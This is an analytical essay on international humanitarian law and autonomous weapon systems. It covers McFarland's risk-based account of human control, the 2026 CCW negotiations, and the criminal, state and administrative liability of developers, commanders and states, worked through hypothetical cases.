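McFarland treats how much human control the law requires as a matter of risk management. The person responsible for a manual weapon has to operate it in a certain way. In an autonomous weapon system, the control system does part of the operating, so the responsible person must instead watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation.

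McFarland identifies three sources of risk specific to AWS. Complex control software may behave in ways its users do not expect. Automated systems also tend to fail when they face challenges their developers did not prepare them for. And an AWS may go into "runaway failure", where it keeps doing the wrong thing because nobody can intervene.

A hypothetical case shows why runaway failure deserves separate treatment. Suppose a commander releases twenty munitions over an area full of tractors, and all of them run the same faulty software, which mistakes a tractor with a raised loader for a rocket launcher. The munitions strike one minute apart. If an operator can stop the rest immediately after the second wrong strike, two tractors are lost. If nobody can stop them, twenty are lost. If the operator needs three and a half minutes to notice the pattern and send the order, three more munitions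 strike first, and five tractors are lost. If all twenty munitions strike within the same minute, the order comes too late to stop any of them.

The average error rate does not show this danger. Suppose twenty gunners each have a separate 5% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle. The group averages one mistake per mission and would almost never make twenty. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that twenty munitions all share the tractor fault, and that otherwise they make no mistakes. The average is still one wrong strike per mission, but one mission in twenty has twenty wrong strikes and the rest have none. An operator who can stop the munitions after the second wrong strike cuts that average from 1 to 0.1. The case for keeping someone able to intervene is therefore strongest where many copies of one program attack in sequence, and it does not depend on people being better than machines at recognising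 targets.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues observe that international regulation of AWS is moving toward risk management, which requires a shared method for assessing the risks, and they adapt one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. McFarland's summary of his article includes no such method. His test depends on how the word "unacceptably" is interpreted, so two armies could apply it in good faith and reach opposite results.

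The language of risk could also soften the law. A risk manager may stop work once a risk is acceptable, but Article 57 requires an attacker to take every feasible precaution, even if the risk is already low. If a cheap data link would halve a small risk to civilians, a risk manager might leave it out, but a commander who could easily have fitted it would struggle to defend leaving it out. McFarland ties the risks to the legal duties themselves, so he probably does not intend the looser standard, but a procurement officer could easily read him that way.

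### Compliance as an optimisation problem

McFarland (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems*, complains that people make isolated arguments for and against AWS and leave the states that bear the legal duties to combine them. He proposes treating the introduction of autonomy into an armed force as constrained optimisation, which in mathematics means finding the best value of something among the options that satisfy a set of conditions. The aim is to find the best balance between the fundamental principles of IHL, of which military necessity and humanity conflict most obviously. The conditions are normative, technological, and strategic or operational.

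A hypothetical case illustrates how the framework can be used. Rocket launchers are hidden in a valley near a village, the enemy is jamming radio signals, and a commander has to destroy at least two launchers before dawn.

- A drone that asks an operator to approve each strike fails a technological condition, because the signal will not get through.
- A strike on the one launcher that scouts have already found fails the operational condition.
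- A drone that roams the whole district for a day fails a legal condition, because the commander cannot foresee whom it will meet.
- A drone that searches the valley for an hour would probably destroy five launchers and kill one civilian.
- A drone that searches the valley for fifteen minutes would probably destroy three launchers, with an expected 0.2 civilian deaths.

The conditions are useful because they eliminate the first three options. They also show that technical limits can prevent greater human control, and that the lawful response may be to attack for a shorter time or not at all. But the commander still has to choose between an hour and fifteen minutes. The longer search gains two launchers but adds 0.8 expected deaths, and IHL does not specify how many deaths are acceptable per launcher. It prohibits "excessive" harm and leaves the attacker to judge what is excessive.

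The framework does not produce an answer, and McFarland does not really claim that it does. He calls it a "high-level" description that people can use to organise and assess arguments. It could also mislead if someone weighed the wrong things. The ban on attacking civilians has to be one of the conditions, because a commander may not trade it for military gain.

### Trust inside limits

An operator who cannot intervene has to trust the weapon, and McFarland has written an article on how that trust relates to control. Engineers usually describe the relationship between people and AI in terms of trust, while lawyers and diplomats speak almost only of control. McFarland borrows a model from Jacovi and colleagues in which trust works like a contract. The user relies on the system to do a specific thing in specific circumstances, such as telling a military vehicle from a civilian one, and the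 trust is warranted if the system is able to do it.

Some researchers who study organisations see trust and control as substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee more can supervise less. Others think each can strengthen the other. McFarland proposes that the law should set limits without prescribing in detail how people keep within them, and that designers should make sure operators never need to trust a system beyond those limits.

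For example, the operator of a drone with fuel for ten minutes has to trust its software to recognise targets within range, but need not trust it to stay out of a town forty minutes away. The proposal adds a sensible rule for designers to the 2022 article, but it leaves trust in the recognition software, which matters most, to testing and review. McFarland also concedes that lawmakers would have to write the limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines, which nobody has yet done.

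### The case for a new rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a binding rule on human control, perhaps as a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *Filling the Empty Box*, they argue that human control should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, ensure that someone can be held accountable for a violation, and keep decisions over people's lives with moral agents.

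The fail-safe job is close to McFarland's concern with runaway failure, and the tractor example supports both. They differ over how general the requirement should be. McFarland would require a person able to intervene only where the duties of attackers demand it, and a weapon with a strong enough record in a narrow enough setting might need none. He would treat the job concerning moral agents as a possible requirement separate from control. He, Amoroso and Tamburrini could agree that states are free to adopt such a rule. He disagrees with the older claim by the group Article 36 that the law already requires control over every individual attack.

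The Red Cross also wants new law. ICRC (2021) is concerned because the effects of these weapons are difficult to anticipate and limit. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It calls for bans on unpredictable AWS and on those that target people, and for restrictions on the rest.

McFarland's reading of existing law comes close to the first of these bans. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can hardly verify its targets or estimate the harm it will cause, so most uses of it near civilians would already be unlawful. A treaty would mainly make the rule clearer and harder to evade. The ban on targeting people, however, would require a new rule, because nothing in his account stops a commander from using a reliable AWS against enemy soldiers in a place without civilians.

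### The talks at the end of 2026

The CCW's parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, after their expert group had spent three years drafting possible "elements" of an agreement. More than 70 states supported using that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

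The United States preferred a non-binding document. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). In October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

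The conference works by consensus, so the majority could not impose its view. The parties told the expert group to write a document on how IHL applies to AWS, "without prejudging its nature", and to report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether the document should be binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition, while CNA (2026) also blames the United States and Israel. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It is still a small advance, because the group previously had only to collect elements for a document and now has to write one.

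McFarland could readily accept the elements that the conference endorsed. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, states should operate AWS under responsible human command, set suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These are mostly ways to perform existing duties and manage the risk of breaching them, and they do not require a person to approve every strike.

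McFarland's legal position is closest to that of the United States. Both hold that existing law can govern AWS, but the United States also infers from this that states need no new limits. That does not follow, as the treaty on anti-personnel mines shows, and McFarland's work on existing law does not claim it. The elements omit the bans that the ICRC wants because the expert group could not agree on what to prohibit. The group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so a binding ban on weapons that target people would need the consent of the governments that voted against negotiating at all.

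## Who can be held responsible for violations

An operator who cannot stop a weapon after launch may still be held responsible for launching it. But campaigners for a ban fear that when an AWS causes an unlawful result, often no one can be held legally responsible. They call this the accountability gap. *Mind the Gap* (2015), written by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sets out the argument in detail.

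Human Rights Watch considers everyone a court might blame for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack. The machine cannot intend anything, and punishing it would deter nobody. Its commander would be directly guilty only in the rare case of deliberate misuse. The programmer may not have foreseen the attack. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish, but a robot lacks the state of mind to commit a crime. In the United States, the armed forces and their contractors are largely immune from victims' lawsuits. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban such weapons.

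The argument covers two situations that call for different answers. In the first, someone behaved badly but the law cannot hold them responsible. In the second, everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed civilians. Convicting someone in the second situation would be unjust, so the lack of a conviction is hardly a gap in criminal law, although the victims are still owed something.

In the book's seventh chapter, *Accountability* (2020), McFarland denies that autonomy would create a gap that deprives the law of its normative power. This claim is fairly narrow, since law can keep its authority even if convictions are rare. He sounded more worried in a 2014 article on whether developers could be liable for war crimes, written with Tim McCormack, another Australian specialist in the law of war. In a 2019 post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC, Jindan-Karena Mann quotes their warning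 that accountability "may not be easily ascribed to those personnel or to their commanders".

### Why McFarland looks to developers

The developers of an autonomous weapon system help determine what it will fire at long before an attack, whereas a rifle's maker has no say in whom a soldier shoots. McFarland and McCormack argue that a system can control so much of what the law regulates that it is no longer reasonable to say the operator alone decided to strike. Developers who share in that decision may also be responsible for violations. McFarland reused part of their article in the book's discussion of developers.

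There he applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge, which means wanting the result or being aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A developer could take part in the crime in several ways, each with its own requirements.

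| Way of taking part | What the developer must do | What the developer must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Committing the crime personally | Carry out the attack, using the weapon as a tool | Mean to attack civilians, or know that this will happen in the ordinary course of events |
| Committing it through another person | Use someone, such as a deceived commander, as an instrument | The same, and also intend to use that person |
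| Aiding and abetting | Help someone else who commits the crime | Act for the purpose of facilitating the crime |
| Contributing to a group's crime | Contribute intentionally to a crime by a group with a common purpose | Aim to further the group's criminal activity, or know that the group intends the crime |

The last two routes require another human to commit a crime. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that this is a serious limit. If the only "wrongdoer" is a machine, there is no crime for the developer to have assisted.

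Timing also makes it harder to hold developers responsible. A war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but developers usually finish their work in peacetime. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* cites McFarland and McCormack for the point that weapons developed before a war don't meet the requirement of overlap in time. Mann applies this to programmers generally, which seems too broad. The objection is strong against treating a developer as the person who commits the crime, but much weaker against treating a developer as someone who assists, because the crime still happens during the war and international tribunals have accepted assistance given far away and long beforehand.

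### An engineer in peacetime

In a hypothetical case, an engineer finishes the targeting software for a patrol drone in 2027, when her country is at peace. War breaks out in 2031, and the drone kills a group of farm workers after its software misclassifies the irrigation pipes they are carrying as rocket launchers.

If the person who tested the software did so properly and had no reason to expect the error, she lacks the mental element that every route to liability requires. The commander who relied on her test results is probably innocent too, in which case nobody has committed a war crime.

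Now suppose the tests had shown that one in every fifty targets the software picked was a civilian, and she approved it anyway. If the drone makes 200 attacks and its errors are independent, she should expect four attacks on civilians, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. She was practically certain that the drone would attack some civilians, but she knew of only a 2% risk in any particular attack. Coco reports a proposal that courts could infer intent from practical certainty, so a prosecutor might rely on the total risk across all the attacks. Judges would probably resist, because the same reasoning could make criminals of people who build ordinary weapons. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the ICC declined, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, to extend liability to risks that the accused foresaw and accepted,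 so the case against her would fail on the element of knowledge.

Another court might be stricter. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness as enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it. That would help a prosecutor more against a commander who launched the drone after reading the test report than against the engineer, whose reckless act came four years before the war.

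Her position changes if officials tell her in 2027 that, once war comes, they will use the drone to clear a border district by killing the villagers. She wants her salary, so she finishes the job. In 2031 a commander carries out the plan, which means she has now helped a human criminal. A charge of aiding and abetting would still fail at the ICC if judges read "purpose" strictly, because she worked for the money and did not care whether anyone died. Under customary law, knowledge is enough, as the appeal judges held in the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. Even at the ICC, the prosecutor could use the rule on group crimes, which requires only that she contributed intentionally and knew what the group intended. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* argues that lawyers often overlook this rule and wrongly treat purpose as the only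 test for complicity. But if the officials form their plan in 2031, after she has left the firm, the knowledge element fails again because she did not know of the plan when she did the work.

Suppose instead that she secretly programs the drone to attack the villagers and the commander suspects nothing. Her intent is now clear, but aiding and abetting still fails because neither the commander nor the drone has committed a crime for her to assist. The prosecutor would have to show either that she committed the crime herself, using the drone as her tool, or that she committed it through the deceived commander. Her lawyers would answer that she wrote the code in peacetime and could not have been aware of an armed conflict. The prosecutor's best reply is that the attack took place in 2031, just as a bomb she set in peacetime to explode during the war would count as a wartime attack. This reply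 is attractive, but judges would have to stretch the requirement that she was aware of the conflict to accept it. A national court could avoid the problem by trying her for murder.

Finally, suppose she is still with the firm in 2031. The army reports that the drone keeps mistaking pipes for launchers, and she sends out an update that leaves the fault in place because fixing it would delay a new feature. The objection about timing no longer applies, since she is now working on the weapon during the war. The mental element remains a problem at the ICC, because she is still only accepting a risk. Software makers often maintain their products for years, so timing may be less of an obstacle in future than it was for McFarland and McCormack, and the requirement of intent and knowledge may matter more.

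McFarland also discusses the Zyklon B case, a precedent on the responsibility of suppliers. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a German firm and his deputy of supplying poison gas to the SS when they knew it would be used to kill people. The court acquitted their technician, after its legal adviser explained that even full knowledge would not make him guilty unless he could influence or prevent the supply. Many engineers on a large weapons project would also lack that influence.

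Coco's survey of the case law cites no decided case about an autonomous weapon and tests the rules on four hypothetical scenarios. Finding a defendant would be hard even with a clear rule, because responsibility is spread thinly among engineers, trainers and operators, as Justice in Conflict observes. The ICC cannot try companies. Stamp (2021), in *Assessments of Liability for Violations of International Law Involving Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the gap lies more in whether existing courts can hear such cases, and she is right that a developer's liability has little effect unless a court has jurisdiction.

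### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

To establish command responsibility, a prosecutor must prove that the superior had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Because it includes "should have known", command responsibility is one of the few ways to hold someone responsible for carelessness. It applies as usual when human subordinates misuse an AWS, because they commit the crime and their commander should have stopped them, but not when the weapon errs by itself.

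Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators could then count as commanders alongside military commanders. The paper's main examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which only suggest targets. Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability for those who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely, and they link this proposal to the idea of "digital co-perpetrators".

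The proposal addresses a real problem, because automation bias can turn a person's approval of a target into a formality, and the people who designed the process deserve scrutiny. But the word "subordinate" fits software poorly. A commander can order soldiers to obey the law and punish them if they refuse, whereas a faulty recogniser needs repair. Coco doubts that control over a weapon is the same kind of thing as control over people, and McFarland's account of autonomous systems as machines leads to the same doubt. The requirement of effective control would also exclude our engineer after she left the firm, though perhaps not a manufacturer that could disable its drones remotely. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and they would probably be wary of extending command responsibility that way too. Of the two proposals, the one about knowing reliance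 looks more promising, because it concerns what a person did and does not require treating software as a subordinate.

### Honest mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, rejects the gap argument. He thinks AWS could be more accurate than soldiers because they are free of human biases, anger and fear, and he compares the mistakes people make with AWS to those they make without them. The comparison has force because a soldier who carelessly mistakes a farm worker for a fighter generally commits no war crime either, since negligence is not enough. If that is acceptable for soldiers, it is hard to see why the same lack of criminal liability should be a reason to reject a machine that makes fewer mistakes.

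Marta Bo's reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), disputes both the picture of humans competing with machines and the idea that accountability gaps for targeting mistakes are inevitable. The first objection is sound, because people choose, test and launch every AWS. A soldier's mistaken shot should therefore be compared with a commander's decision to release a drone with a known error rate of one in fifty. The commander's decision looks much more like recklessness than an honest mistake, because the commander had an afternoon to read a test report, while the soldier may have been afraid and had two seconds to decide.

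Whether a court could punish that recklessness depends on the mental element. According to Justice in Conflict, Bo blames the ICC's rigid reading of Article 30 for entrenching the gap. Mann would change the intent requirement to cover people who recklessly design or launch such weapons, and Coco suggests that states consider lower thresholds. McFarland's book also recommends ways to accommodate AWS in the Rome Statute, which is in slight tension with his rejection of the gap. The two positions are consistent if he means that the law applies to AWS but needs some changes to apply well.

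Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that there is a difficulty but thinks most commentators misidentify its source, which she says is IHL's unsettled treatment of mistakes rather than AI. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law at all when its forces attack civilians they honestly and reasonably believe to be fighters. Although this doesn't help the victims, it supports Heller's point that AWS are not unique.

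### Making states pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapons they use. McFarland finds that autonomous weapons would not greatly affect the law of state responsibility, and would affect it less than the other forms of legal responsibility. But he doubts that state responsibility alone is enough to restrain violations.

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, starts from a similar view and proposes to strengthen it. She thinks AWS are too useful to ban but will cause some terrible accidents because they are unpredictable. One of her examples is a torpedo-armed system that patrols for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. She argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable for such harm unless someone acted intentionally or recklessly. Instead, the state should be liable for it as a "war tort", much as tort law makes people pay for injuries that are not crimes.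 She compares the present to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many strangers and courts developed new liability rules. She also argues for strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault.

Strict liability can deter carelessness without finding anyone guilty, but how well it does so depends on the size of the payment. If a state must pay $5 million for each civilian its drones wrongly kill, and it expects four such deaths in a campaign, it saves money by spending up to $10 million on software that halves the number. At $50,000 a death, the same software would save it only $100,000 in payments, and the state may not bother.

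Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither condemns the guilty nor shows that justice has been done. That justifies keeping criminal law for people who behaved badly, but it is a poor reason to deny payment to the families on the cruise ship, where perhaps nobody did. Scharf and Bazzy would rather adapt criminal law than rely on strict liability, but this hardly counts against Crootof's proposal, because they are concerned with whom to convict and she would make a state pay.

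The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of IHL, so the doubt about honest mistakes applies here too. If a reasonable mistake is not a violation, there is no tort, unless strict liability also removes the requirement of a violation. Second, states would have to agree to pay. Crootof notes that in environmental law, states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability but brought few of them into force. The states most likely to use AWS would also have the most to lose by signing a treaty on war torts.

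### Discipline and advance duties

McFarland surveys tort law and administrative law as alternatives to criminal trials. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked". An armed force can investigate an incident, withdraw a weapon, and discipline or dismiss a careless officer, all without proving that anyone intended to kill civilians. In this part of the book, McFarland refers to the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The armed forces could learn from the resulting deaths without first showing that the crews had committed murder. However, the armed force judges itself, often in private, and may investigate the death of a pilot more thoroughly than the death of a foreign farm worker.

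He also treats some duties as accountability in advance, including teaching soldiers the law, giving commanders legal advisers and reviewing new weapons. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) likewise extends state responsibility to acts and omissions during development. On this view, a state that skips a required review has broken the law even if no one can prove what went wrong in a later attack.

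This suits McFarland's account of AWS better than criminal trials do, because if the important decisions happen early, it makes sense to check them early. A review can also catch an honest error that no criminal court could punish, and it would leave evidence. In the engineer's case, the file would show whether she reported the one-in-fifty error rate, who read her report, and who approved the drone for farmland. If she reported the rate honestly, the blame moves to the officials who accepted the rate. But such reviews are rare and secretive, so the farm workers' families would probably never see the file.
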